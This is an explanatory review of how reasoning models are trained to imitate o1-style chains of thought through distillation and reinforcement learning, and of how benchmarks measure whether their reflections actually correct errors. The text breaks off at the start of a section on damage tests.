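# Reasoning and reflection in models trained to imitate o1-style deliberation: what the evidence shows

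## How are models trained to imitate o1-style deliberation?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often thousands of tokens long, before it gives its answer. This working is called the model's *trace*, or chain of thought. Most of a trace is plain calculation and argument, but some passages, called *reflections*, re-examine an earlier step or answer. Reflections make a trace read like someone thinking aloud. It is harder to tell whether they also find and fix mistakes, because a model can learn to write them simply by copying examples.

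### What o1 showed and what OpenAI hid

This kind of model became widely known on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model makes its own attempts at a task and a reward strengthens the successful ones. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average with a single attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-4o. o1's accuracy rose steadily with more training and with more time spent on each answer. OpenAI attributed the improvement to the chain of thought, in which o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes".

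Outsiders could do little to check that, because OpenAI hid the raw traces and showed users a summary written by the model. OpenAI argued that a trace can help a company monitor its model only if the company does not train the trace to look compliant, and that users should not see traces without such training. It also cited competitive advantage as a reason for hiding them. Other laboratories therefore had impressive scores and a few sample traces from the announcement, but no description of the method. Attempts to replicate o1 began within days.

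In *O1 Replication Journey*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), a group led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, started by counting words in eight of the samples. The mathematics sample ran to 18,751 tokens and contained "But" 42 times, "Wait" 14 times and "Alternatively" 7 times. A reading-comprehension sample ran to 757 tokens, and "Wait" was not among its frequent words. The group read "Wait" and "Alternatively" as signs of self-correction, but a word count can't show whether the model was correcting itself.

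A short invented trace shows the pattern. The problem: how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6?

> There are 25 multiples of 4 up to 100 and 16 multiples of 6. 25 + 16 = 41, so the answer is 41. Wait, 12 is a multiple of both, so I counted it twice. The same goes for every multiple of 12, and there are 8 of those. 41 − 8 = 33. Let me try this on a smaller range. From 1 to 12 there are four such numbers (4, 6, 8 and 12), and the method also gives 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. The answer is 33.

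Both 41 and the first 33 are *candidate answers*, answers that appear in a trace before the final one. The passage that opens with "Wait" is a *corrective reflection* because it replaces a wrong candidate answer with a right one. The trial on the smaller range is a *confirmatory reflection* because it leaves the answer of 33 unchanged.

### Traces built by search

Qin and colleagues didn't have o1's reasoning traces, so they had to create their own. Ordinary training data contains only the correct steps from problem to answer, and they called training on it shortcut learning. Their alternative, *journey learning*, trains a model on the whole exploration, including the mistakes.

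Each trace came from a tree of solution steps. A mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to write one step per line, proposed several first steps for a problem, then several continuations of each, down to a fixed depth. Three continuations at each of ten levels would give 59,049 steps at the last level alone, so a second model judged the steps and pruned the tree. In the final version, that judge was o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1. A program then traversed the tree depth-first. On the way to the right answer, it sometimes followed a wrong branch to its end before returning to the correct path. The text of the steps it visited, with the judge's reasons attached to the wrong ones, formed a draft trace. Models trained on these drafts performed poorly, so GPT-4o rewrote the drafts as smooth prose while keeping the errors, reflections and corrections.

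This yielded 327 traces. A model trained on them scored 47.0% on 500 problems from MATH, a standard set of competition questions. The same starting model scored 38.6% when trained instead on 327 clean solutions taken from the same trees. A second starting model scored 42.8% with the traces and 34.8% with the clean solutions.

The comparison uses the same problems for both conditions, which makes it better than most from that autumn. But the journey traces contain corrections, are longer, and were polished by GPT-4o, and any of these could account for the eight-point difference. Qin and colleagues offered their explanation of why long traces work as a hypothesis and said they lacked sufficient evidence for it.

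One of their sample outputs shows how uneven the learned checking was. The task was to find two unknown coefficients in a product of polynomials. The model made an arithmetic error and got a = −3.5. It put this value into the next equation, obtained −16 = −10 − 7, and wrote that this "checks", although the right side is −17. The equation after that came out as 6 = 7, and the model then wrote "Wait a second" and found the correct value, −3. The tone was much the same in the check that missed the error as in the one that caught it.

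### Traces copied from a stronger model

By late November 2024 the Shanghai group had found a much easier route, *distillation*, in which a *student* model learns from the output of a *teacher*, here from its traces. For the second part of *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave o1 olympiad-level problems with numerical answers and collected tens of thousands of long solutions. This took careful prompting, because o1's internal text was not available. They then used the solutions for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training in which a model learns to predict given texts token by token. The student was Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open mathematics model. A preparatory round had already accustomed it to longer answers, using existing solutions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to be longer and more detailed.

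The student solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024. o1-preview, the early version of o1 then on sale, solved 12, and o1-mini solved 21. On MATH, the student scored 87.2% and o1-preview 85.5%, with the student using about 50% more tokens. The phrase "Surpassing O1-preview" in the paper's subtitle therefore refers to a lead of one AIME problem and 1.7 percentage points on MATH.

Huang and colleagues published the result largely as a warning. They suspected that many groups were copying o1 without saying so. They argued that a student model cannot outperform its teacher, and that a laboratory that only copies never learns to build the search and training methods that produced the teacher. They also worried that young researchers would learn what works but not why. Their experiment did not test whether the teacher's performance limits the student's. Their student performed well below o1-mini,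 which is consistent with such a limit but also with other explanations. They also saw gains outside mathematics, and the student became slightly less likely to accept false premises.

Copying o1 had a further drawback. What the public could see was a summary, and Min, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Imitate, Explore, and Self-Improve*, rejected o1 as a teacher for that reason. This group, at Renmin University of China, had first tried a tree search at answering time, with a trained judge to guide it. The judge did not carry over to new subjects and the search was slow. Then two models appeared that displayed their real traces, DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview and QwQ-32B-preview, and the group turned to those. Its system, STILL-2, has three phases:

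1. *Imitate.* The student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, learns from a few thousand copied traces to write a long thought and then a solution.
2. *Explore.* The student makes up to 20 attempts at each hard problem, and the researchers keep attempts that reach the known answer.
3. *Self-improve.* They add these to the copied traces and train again, starting afresh from the original model.

Imitation alone produced most of the improvement. Training on 3,900 copied traces raised the student's AIME 2024 score from 13.3% to 46.7%, not far below its two teachers' 52.5% and 50.0%. With 1,100 copied traces, it reached 33.3%. Adding 700 of the student's own successful attempts to those 1,100 traces brought the score to 40.0%, adding 1,600 brought it to 46.7%, and adding 1,800 brought it to 40.0% again. The exam has 30 problems, so these last four scores correspond to 10, 12, 14 and 12 problems solved, and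 Min and colleagues acknowledge that their AIME results fluctuate.

Their data cleaning matters more for the question of reflection. They had noticed that longer examples produced better student models, so they removed the short ones. A student trained on the remaining examples will write at length whether or not the extra text helps.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a full training method for a model in o1's class (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The company first trained a base model with RL alone, rewarding correct answers and the required format. This model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. As training went on, its traces grew longer and contained more reflections, including the much-quoted "aha moment", although nobody had supplied examples of reflection.

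R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek returned to imitation for R1, the model it meant people to use. It collected R1-Zero traces that had reached correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more on that pattern, and people checked the output. Training on thousands of these examples taught R1 to reason in the first person, a style chosen to improve user experience. Guo and colleagues write that the vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and concede that the style may inspire unwarranted trust. The checkpoint trained on these examples scored only 59.0% on AIME, which they attribute to the small size of the dataset. RL raised the score to 74.0%, and another round each of SFT and RL brought it to 79.8% in the finished R1.

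For that later SFT round, DeepSeek sampled several traces per problem, kept only the roughly 600,000 with correct answers, and added some 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and factual questions. It then used the same data to fine-tune six smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with no RL afterwards. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3% in the same table. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6%. To test whether a small model could reach that level without training on the traces, DeepSeek instead gave the same 32-billion-parameter base model more than 10,000 steps of RL, and it scored 47.0%.

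Other comparisons also favor distillation over RL, but by very different margins. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports benchmark averages of 71.55 for DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model and 58.45 for its RL-trained one, but cites a similar test by Mistral in which the distilled model led by only 60.71 to 58.91. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a model distilled from just 920 R1 traces on old AIME problems beat 32-billion-parameter models whose RL had used tens of thousands of problems. The distilled model's answers were also much longer. For smaller models, then, distillation has produced good scores with fewer resources than RL. These results can't show how much of the advantage comes from the reflections, since the distilled models also copied R1's methods and calculations.

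### A thousand examples or fewer

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how few traces are enough for imitation. It began with 59,029 questions and traces from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, removed badly formatted items and questions that either of two ordinary models could solve, then drew 1,000 from the rest, spread across 50 subject areas and with a preference for longer traces. Training on these took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training on all 59,000 traces gave no substantial gain over the chosen 1,000, while training on a random 1,000 did much worse.

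The researchers' own grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning, and the student still improved. DeepSeek, by contrast, had discarded every wrong answer. Much of what the student learns from the teacher evidently doesn't depend on the teacher being right.

The s1 paper also introduced *budget forcing*, a technique that has been widely copied. When the model is about to stop, the software suppresses the marker that ends the trace and appends "Wait". In the paper's example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets 2 and tries to finish. With "Wait" added, it counts again and gets 3. This is a clear case of corrective reflection, but the software prompted the recheck. Budget forcing raised the score on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems out of 30. The gain flattened out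 by the sixth "Wait", and Muennighoff and colleagues found that too many could send the model into loops. A later version, s1.1, replaced Gemini's traces with R1's, according to the review *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on 817 examples, picked from tens of millions of candidate problems, scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH. Earlier models fine-tuned on a hundred times as much data scored 6.5% and 59.2%. The paper's proposed explanation is that the model has already learned its mathematics in pre-training, the initial training on vast amounts of text, and that a few well-made examples serve as "cognitive templates" for using it. However, the comparison changes both the quality and the quantity of the examples, so it cannot show that few examples are enough in general.

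Comparing scores across papers requires care. Muennighoff and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before any imitation training, at 26.7% on AIME 2024, while Min and colleagues measured the same model at 13.3%. The difference, four problems, is larger than many of the improvements in dispute.

### What the two kinds of training reward

The difference between imitation and RL is easiest to see in what each one optimises. Let $x$ be a problem, $y$ a trace with its final answer, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ the probabilities that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the next token. SFT on a collection $D$ of traces minimises

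$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

The loss sums over every token with equal weight. In the invented trace about multiples of 4 and 6, the student therefore learns to write the wrong 41 as well as the "Wait" that follows it. The loss does not distinguish the error from its correction. A student could lower this loss considerably by learning that a candidate answer tends to precede a "Wait", without learning to tell when the answer is wrong.

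RL with verifiable rewards maximises something else:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right],$$

where $P$ is the supply of problems and $r(x,y)$ is 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. Here the model itself writes $y$. DeepSeek's version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples 16 attempts at each problem and compares them with one another. Attempt $i$ receives the advantage

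$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

The full objective also limits the size of each update and penalises drift away from a reference model. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

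Under RL, a habit of reflection becomes more common only if attempts that contain it succeed more often. This favors useful reflection, and SFT has no equivalent mechanism. But every token in a successful attempt shares the same advantage, so an unnecessary "let me double-check" gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

### The recipe in 2026

SFT has another weakness, which grows with the length of the trace. The student trains on the teacher's text but then has to continue from its own. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, cite an older result on imitation learning: in the worst case, the total error caused by a small error rate grows with the square of the number of steps. Traces run to thousands of steps, and the teacher's clean text doesn't show the student how to continue after a mistake the teacher never made.

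*On-policy distillation* addresses this by having the student write while the teacher scores. In a common form, each token's score is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability for it to the student's. Suppose the student has just written the wrong 41 and continues with "So", which had a probability of 0.6 under the student and 0.1 under the teacher. The score is log(0.1/0.6), or −1.8, and training makes "So" less likely at that point. If the student had written "Wait", with a probability of 0.05 under the student and 0.5 under the teacher, the score would have been +2.3. The student thus gets feedback on every token, as in SFT, but on its own mistakes, as in RL. Song and Zheng note two limits. A negative score makes a token less likely without showing what should replace it, and even a capable teacher can give misleading scores when the preceding text is faulty.

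The usual recipe in 2026 combines these methods. Developers first fine-tune a model on traces, which teaches it the format and gives it reasonable starting ability. They then train it on its own output by RL, on-policy distillation or both. They rely mainly on RL for large models and use distillation more for smaller models in the same family. The title of the Nemotron-Cascade 2 report, which *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites, includes both "Cascade RL" and "Multi-Domain On-Policy Distillation". Distillation may use several teacher models, each specialized in one field. Some recipes now also discourage length. For example, LG used preference training to favor brevity as well as correctness in EXAONE-4.0.

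The AIME scores of 2024 and early 2025 are now dated. Reasoning models now also work as agents that call tools, read the results and keep a memory over many turns, and Song and Zheng survey distillation methods for such agents.

### Three tests of genuine reflection

Neither SFT nor RL specifically rewards reflections for catching errors, so a reflection's wording is poor evidence that the model caught one. Three tests provide better evidence.

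The first is correction, meaning that reflection should turn wrong answers into right ones. Applying it requires finding the candidate answers in a trace, marking each as right or wrong, and counting the changes in both directions, because a model that abandons right answers as often as it corrects wrong ones has gained nothing. The count should also include wrong answers that remain unchanged after reflection. In the invented trace, the passage about multiples of 12 passes, but the trial on a smaller range does not, even if it was sensible.

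Removing a reflection tests whether it affects the result. If the invented trace is cut right after 41 and the model is forced to answer, it will probably answer 41. If only the trial on the smaller range is deleted, 33 remains. This test requires editing the text, as budget forcing does, though budget forcing adds a "Wait" instead of removing something. It also requires repeated runs, since a model can answer the same question differently each time.

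Reflection should also appear in the right places, which are after errors and at doubtful steps, and seldom on a sum like 5 + 4. Guo and colleagues found that R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple competition problems from 2024 and more than 18,000 on the hardest. That is encouraging, but part of the restraint on easy questions came from the training examples, which included deliberately brief traces for sums such as 1 + 1. Total length is also a coarse measure, because a model can write more on a hard problem and still miss the one line that is wrong.

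## How is reflection measured, and how far can the benchmarks be trusted?

Counting how often reflection corrects an answer requires reading the traces. Most papers instead report the share of problems with a correct final answer, which is easier to measure. A few benchmarks use human annotators or a second language model to read the traces, but their estimates of how much of the reflection is useful differ widely.

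### What a right answer leaves open

Studies of imitation training commonly use four tests that grade only the final answer. AIME has 30 problems, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999. MATH-500 is a 500-problem sample of MATH. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote so that a web search would not answer them. OlympiadBench has thousands of olympiad-level mathematics and physics problems in English and Chinese, some with diagrams.

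These tests are now largely too easy for the strongest models of late 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, lists MATH-500, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond as legacy evaluations on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. MATH-500 left little room for improvement even in spring 2025, when Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured a 7-billion-parameter student of R1 at 94.1% in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. AIME is still useful for comparing small students, which provide much of the evidence on imitation.

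A score that counts only correct final answers cannot show that reflection occurred. For example, two hypothetical models could each solve 70 out of 100 problems. The first gets all 70 right with its first candidate answer, and its later checks change nothing. The second gets 50 right with its first candidate answer, then reflection corrects 25 wrong answers and spoils 5 right ones, for a net gain of 20. Comparisons of scores before and after training are ambiguous in the same way.

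### Noise in a 30-problem exam

On AIME, one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Suppose a model's true accuracy on problems of this type is 50%. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091,$$

or about 9 points. A measured score of 50% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 32% to 68%. For MATH-500 the same formula gives 2.2 points.

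Researchers reduce this noise by running the exam several times and averaging. Practice varies a good deal. DeepSeek averaged 64 runs for its distilled models, while LIMO's 57.1% came from a single run, according to the settings that Hochlehnert and colleagues compiled. But averaging removes only part of the noise. If $p_i$ is the model's chance of solving problem $i$, $n$ the number of problems and $K$ the number of runs, the variance of the average score is

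$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,]}{nK}.$$

The left-hand term comes from the choice of problems and does not depend on $K$. Suppose a model always solves 10 of the 30 problems, never solves another 10, and solves the remaining 10 half the time. The choice of problems then contributes a standard error of 7.5 points, and the randomness of a single run contributes 5.3. Their squares add, which gives the 9.1 points above. Averaging 64 runs reduces the 5.3 to 0.7, which gives a precise score for these 30 problems, but the 7.5 stays the same because extra runs don't make the problems more representative.

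Comparing two models on the same exam cancels only some of this. A hard exam is hard for both models, but an exam with a lot of geometry still favors whichever model is better at geometry.

Scores also depend on the evaluation settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. They report that scores varied by 5 to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens, moved scores by up to 15 points. The same model's AIME 2024 score differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters. One student model, s1.1-7B, scored 22.2% in one evaluation program and 17.7% in another, though a second model scored 26.6% in both.

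If the limit on output length is too low, it cuts off long traces while the model is still checking its work, and the model never gives its answer. A model that reflects a lot can then score lower than one that reflects less, even if it reasons just as well. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend setting a generous limit, running at least ten seeds on a small exam, tuning the settings to each model, and publishing the code and outputs.

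### Published gains, measured again

The same group retested published models under one setup, with ten runs for each AIME exam. The table shows some of the results, giving the average score and standard deviation across runs in per cent. The starting model in the first block is one that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, and in the second it is an ordinary instruction-following model.

| Model | Training added | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
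|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | none (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS2 | RL | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| FastCuRL | RL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | RL | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none (starting point) | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 |
| s1.1-7B | SFT on traces | 19.0 ± 3.2 | 21.0 ± 5.5 |
| OpenThinker-7B | SFT on traces | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 26.0 ± 4.4 |
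| OpenThinker2-7B | SFT on traces | 53.0 ± 4.6 | 41.0 ± 5.0 |

Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but in the retest none of their three models differed significantly from its starting point. Of the RL models built on the 1.5-billion-parameter student, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks. RL on models without prior distillation did better, but its AIME gains were smaller on the newer exam. Oat-Zero-7B's score, for example, rose from 20.7% to 28.0% on AIME 2024 but only from 8.7% to 8.8% on AIME 2025. SFT on traces produced large gains that mostly carried over.

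The paper overstates one of its claims. It concludes that the RL methods do not significantly outperform the starting model because, in its opening figure, their gains fall within the spread of the starting model's runs. But an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points on AIME 2024 has a standard error of about 2.6, so it is very unlikely to be due to random seeds alone. Open-RS2's lead of 2.6 points has a standard error of about 2.9, so it could easily be due to the seeds.

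The retest also doesn't settle whether SFT is better than RL, because the SFT students learned from much stronger teachers, while most of the RL runs began with a small model that had already learned from R1. It does show that a gain of a few points on one AIME exam, from one or a few runs, is weak evidence. This applies to several results from the first replications of o1, including the two extra problems that s1 solved with budget forcing.

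SFT has its own form of overfitting. OpenThinker2 scored far higher than its predecessor on AIME but lower on benchmarks for which its developers had not published results: 81.6% versus 88.3% on MATH-500, and 46.9% versus 55.6% on OlympiadBench. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that the choice of training data favored the benchmarks the developers did report.

### How many reflections are useful?

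He, Li and colleagues (2025) measured reflection more directly in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* They had people label 1,236 traces, at about $15 each, to build a benchmark called DeltaBench. The traces came from R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and covered mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. GPT-4 divided each trace into sections, 16 on average. Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates then marked whether each section was useful, whether it contained an error, and whether it contained an effective reflection, meaning one that led to the right answer.

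By that standard, about 68% of the reflections were useless. The valid share ranged from 30% to 40% across models, was highest for R1, and was higher in mathematics than in other fields. It is probably higher in ordinary use, because the annotators worked on traces that automatic checks had already selected as likely to contain errors. A trace that ends in a wrong answer contains few reflections that led to a right one.

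R1 looks far better in *THINK-Bench* (Li, Chang and Wu, 2025), which gave eleven models 1,375 questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, about half of them simple and half difficult. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, judged each reflection in the traces, counting it as valid if it correctly identified an earlier error or offered a new insight that confirmed an earlier conclusion. R1 scored 90.9%, and the best model, Qwen3-235B, scored 92.2%. R1's distilled students scored 61.9% at 1.5 billion parameters, 77.7% at 7 billion, 82.4% at 14 billion and 84.5% at 32 billion. The students all trained on the same traces, so the smaller ones seem to have picked up the habit of reflecting but less of the ability to do it usefully.

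R1's reflections score below 40% on DeltaBench and 91% on THINK-Bench because the two benchmarks measure different things. DeltaBench measures whether a reflection led to the right answer, on traces selected for errors. THINK-Bench also counts confirmatory reflections, and its questions are ones that R1 mostly answers correctly (88.8%). It focuses on what the model writes after first reaching the right answer, so a model can score very well without correcting a mistake.

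Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, replaced the single label "valid" with a finer coding scheme. It sorts the steps of a trace into 17 categories, four of which are forms of reflection:

- self-monitoring, which looks back over the reasoning for errors;
- causal attribution, which works out why an attempt failed or succeeded;
- strategy regulation, which changes the plan in response;
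- counterfactual thinking, which asks what would have happened under other conditions.

These can work together, as in one of R1's traces. The trace points out that a region with a stated area of 288 could not fit inside a triangle whose computed area was 81. It then identifies the cause, which was that the coordinates came from the code for a drawing that used a different scale, and the solution starts over. The main dataset contains 277,534 steps, nearly all from R1's work on mathematics. Such sequences were rare in it, and most reflections stopped at self-monitoring.

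The checks that R1 and QwQ made after reaching an answer were especially unproductive. R1 corrected only five wrong answers, and all five corrections were to formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. The models mostly repeated their earlier reasoning.

Chen, Wu and colleagues then tried to get better reflection from the same models. They took 62 traces in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut each one just after that answer, and used instructions and examples to prompt the model to explain what had gone wrong and adjust its approach. The model reached the right answer in 43 cases (69%), which suggests that it could often correct itself but did not do so unprompted. However, all 62 answers were wrong, so asking what had gone wrong gave the model a hint it would not otherwise have had. The result also does not show how many right answers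 the same prompt would spoil, or how many of the 62 wrong ones the model would have fixed on a second attempt without it.

Newer models may check themselves better. When the group applied its scheme to the more recent MiniMax-M2, self-monitoring was more common in correct traces than in incorrect ones, unlike in the earlier models. Causal attribution was still uncommon.

The different standards can be tried out on the invented trace about multiples of 4 and 6.

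| Method | "Wait, 12 is a multiple of both, so I counted it twice" | "Let me try this on a smaller range" |
|---|---|---|
| Counting "wait" and similar words | counts it | misses it |
| DeltaBench | valid | valid only if the annotator thinks it led to the answer |
| THINK-Bench | valid, because it finds an error | valid, because it adds new support |
| 17-category scheme | self-monitoring and causal attribution | self-monitoring |

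A percentage of "valid reflections" therefore means little without a definition of the term. None of these measures fully tracks how often reflection corrects wrong answers, makes right answers wrong, and leaves wrong answers unchanged, although comparing answers before and after a final check comes close.

### Puzzles that invite backtracking

Labels would be unnecessary if a problem could not be solved without reflection. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems among puzzles. Their benchmark, *LR²Bench*, contains 850 puzzles: crosswords, acrostics, logic puzzles, cryptograms, Sudoku grids and drop quotes (where letters must be placed in the correct rows to spell out a quotation). Each puzzle has many interlocking constraints, so a solver typically makes a guess, runs into a contradiction and goes back. The main score, exact match, requires every part of the puzzle to be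 right.

OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 23.6%, R1 20.0% and GPT-4o 3.2%. R1 solved 42.5% of the logic puzzles and GPT-4o 3.5%. The gap was much smaller for individual parts of puzzles, where R1 got 58.4% right and GPT-4o 43.7%. GPT-4o could fill in many of the words and cells but rarely made them all fit together, as one would expect of a model that doesn't backtrack. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores don't show how hard the puzzles are for current models.

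The puzzles may not force a solver to backtrack. In the Sudoku that Chen, Wei and colleagues use as an illustration, the top row of a 4 × 4 grid reads blank, 3, blank, 1, so the blanks must hold a 2 and a 4. QwQ-32B-Preview guessed 2 for the first blank, which put the 4 in the third column. That column already had a 4, so the model backtracked and swapped the numbers. A solver that checked the third column first would have filled in the row without guessing. The better a model is at choosing its next step, the less reflection such a puzzle requires, and exact match scores both routes the same.

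A low score can also have several causes. Crosswords test general knowledge, and no model solved an acrostic. The researchers read 50 cryptogram responses from each of two models. R1 gave up and offered its best guess in 39, while QwQ gave up with a partial answer in 26 and ran out of space in another 15. Some models got stuck restating a contradiction they had found. That last failure is informative about reflection because noticing an error did not lead to a correction, but the researchers had to read the responses to discover it.

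### How reliable are the labels?

Counting words is the easiest way to measure reflection, but the least reliable. Li and colleagues estimate how often a model changes its approach by counting phrases such as "alternatively" and "wait a moment". QwQ-Plus averaged 22.6 of these per response and answered 89.6% of questions correctly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.28 and answered 94.3% correctly. More careful counting also fails to show that more reflection means better reasoning. In the coding scheme of Chen, Wu and colleagues, reflective steps made up an average of 23.3% of correct traces and 22.1% of incorrect ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

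A language model used as a judge may not recognise errors. The other half of DeltaBench tests this by asking models to list the faulty sections of a trace. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, found 57% of the faulty sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 40.8%. R1 scored 28.4% and o1-preview 27.0%, no better than many ordinary models. R1 was also 36% worse at criticising its own traces than those of other models, which is a bad sign for self-correction.

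Models distilled from R1 did even worse. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 16.3%, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size and family, scored 26.7%. Training on R1's many self-checks evidently didn't make the distilled model good at critique. However, the task also requires following instructions about how to report errors, and distillation on traces may have weakened that ability, which could explain part of the gap.

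He and colleagues did not test Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the judge in THINK-Bench, so these results don't directly measure that judge. Claude was also one of the models THINK-Bench evaluated, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the benchmark's results. In their tables, Claude's reflection quality is 76.5% overall, but 93.0% on simple questions and 90.3% on difficult ones. An overall average cannot be lower than both of its parts if all three numbers cover the same responses in the same way. Three of the four distilled students show the same pattern, so small differences between models in reflection quality deserve little weight.

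Chen, Wu and colleagues did compare their machine labels with human ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled most of the steps, using a prompt that the group had refined against expert labels. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate that chance alone would produce. Two labellers who agree on 90% of steps when chance would give 50% have a kappa of 0.8. The machine reached 0.811 when all labels were pooled, but 0.594 when each category counted equally. The drop comes mainly from rare categories, and these include causal attribution and counterfactual thinking, the deeper kinds of reflection that the paper's argument depends on.

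Even 0.811 may overstate the agreement. The researchers did the human annotation themselves and, to save effort, started from the machine's labels and corrected them. People tend to leave a plausible label in place. Chen, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement is not optimal but say their main findings also hold in the human-labelled part of the data. For the four categories behind those findings, the difference between correct and incorrect traces in the machine labels falls within the range estimated from the human labels. However, the human labels cover only 30 traces, and all four ranges include zero. For self-monitoring, the range runs from −7.3 to +9.2 percentage points. Many different machine results would have fallen within these ranges, including some with differences in the opposite direction. The finding about answers before and after a final check is better supported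 because it depends much less on the fine categories.

DeltaBench has the strongest human labelling of the three. Three annotators first labelled each trace, followed by reviewers and spot checks, and some batches overlapped so that the team could compare annotators. He et al. still allow for subjective bias, and judging whether a reflection helped is harder than checking whether a sum is right.

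The choice of traces can matter as much as the labelling. DeltaBench favors traces with errors, while *Filtered Reasoning Score* (April 2026) evaluates reasoning quality on the traces in which a model is most confident. That may be sensible for comparing reasoning in general, but for reflection it risks leaving out the most interesting cases, since a model has the least reason to revise an answer when its confidence is high.

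Contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training data, affects both types of benchmark. It raises scores directly on answer-only tests. The AIME gains that disappeared on the 2025 exam may be a sign of contamination, though developers could also have produced them by repeatedly choosing the model version that did best on the 2024 exam. The effect is harder to see in a trace benchmark. THINK-Bench, for example, draws on the public problem sets MATH-500, AIME and GPQA. A model that has memorized an answer has no mistake to correct, so its checks will all confirm what it already wrote, but a judge could still rate them as valid reflections. Most of the puzzles in LR²Bench came from websites and newspapers in 2024, so they were fresh for the models of early 2025 but not for those trained since.

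## What does a student learn from copied traces: facts, words or structure?

A copied trace contains calculations, characteristic words such as "Wait", and an order in which one step leads to the next. A higher score after training doesn't show which of these helped. Several groups have tested this by damaging only one property of the traces at a time. If the student does just as well after training on the damaged traces, that property can't have mattered much.

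### Damaging one property at a time

The broadest set of these tests is in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, by Li, Cao and colleagues at Berkeley (2025). They had already raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's AIME 2024 score from 16.7% to 56.7% by fine-tuning it on 17,000 R1 traces. For the damage tests, they used 4,618 mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, all with correct answers, and trained the same starting model separately on the intact traces and on each damaged version. They also trained it on an equal number of traces that ended in wrong answers.

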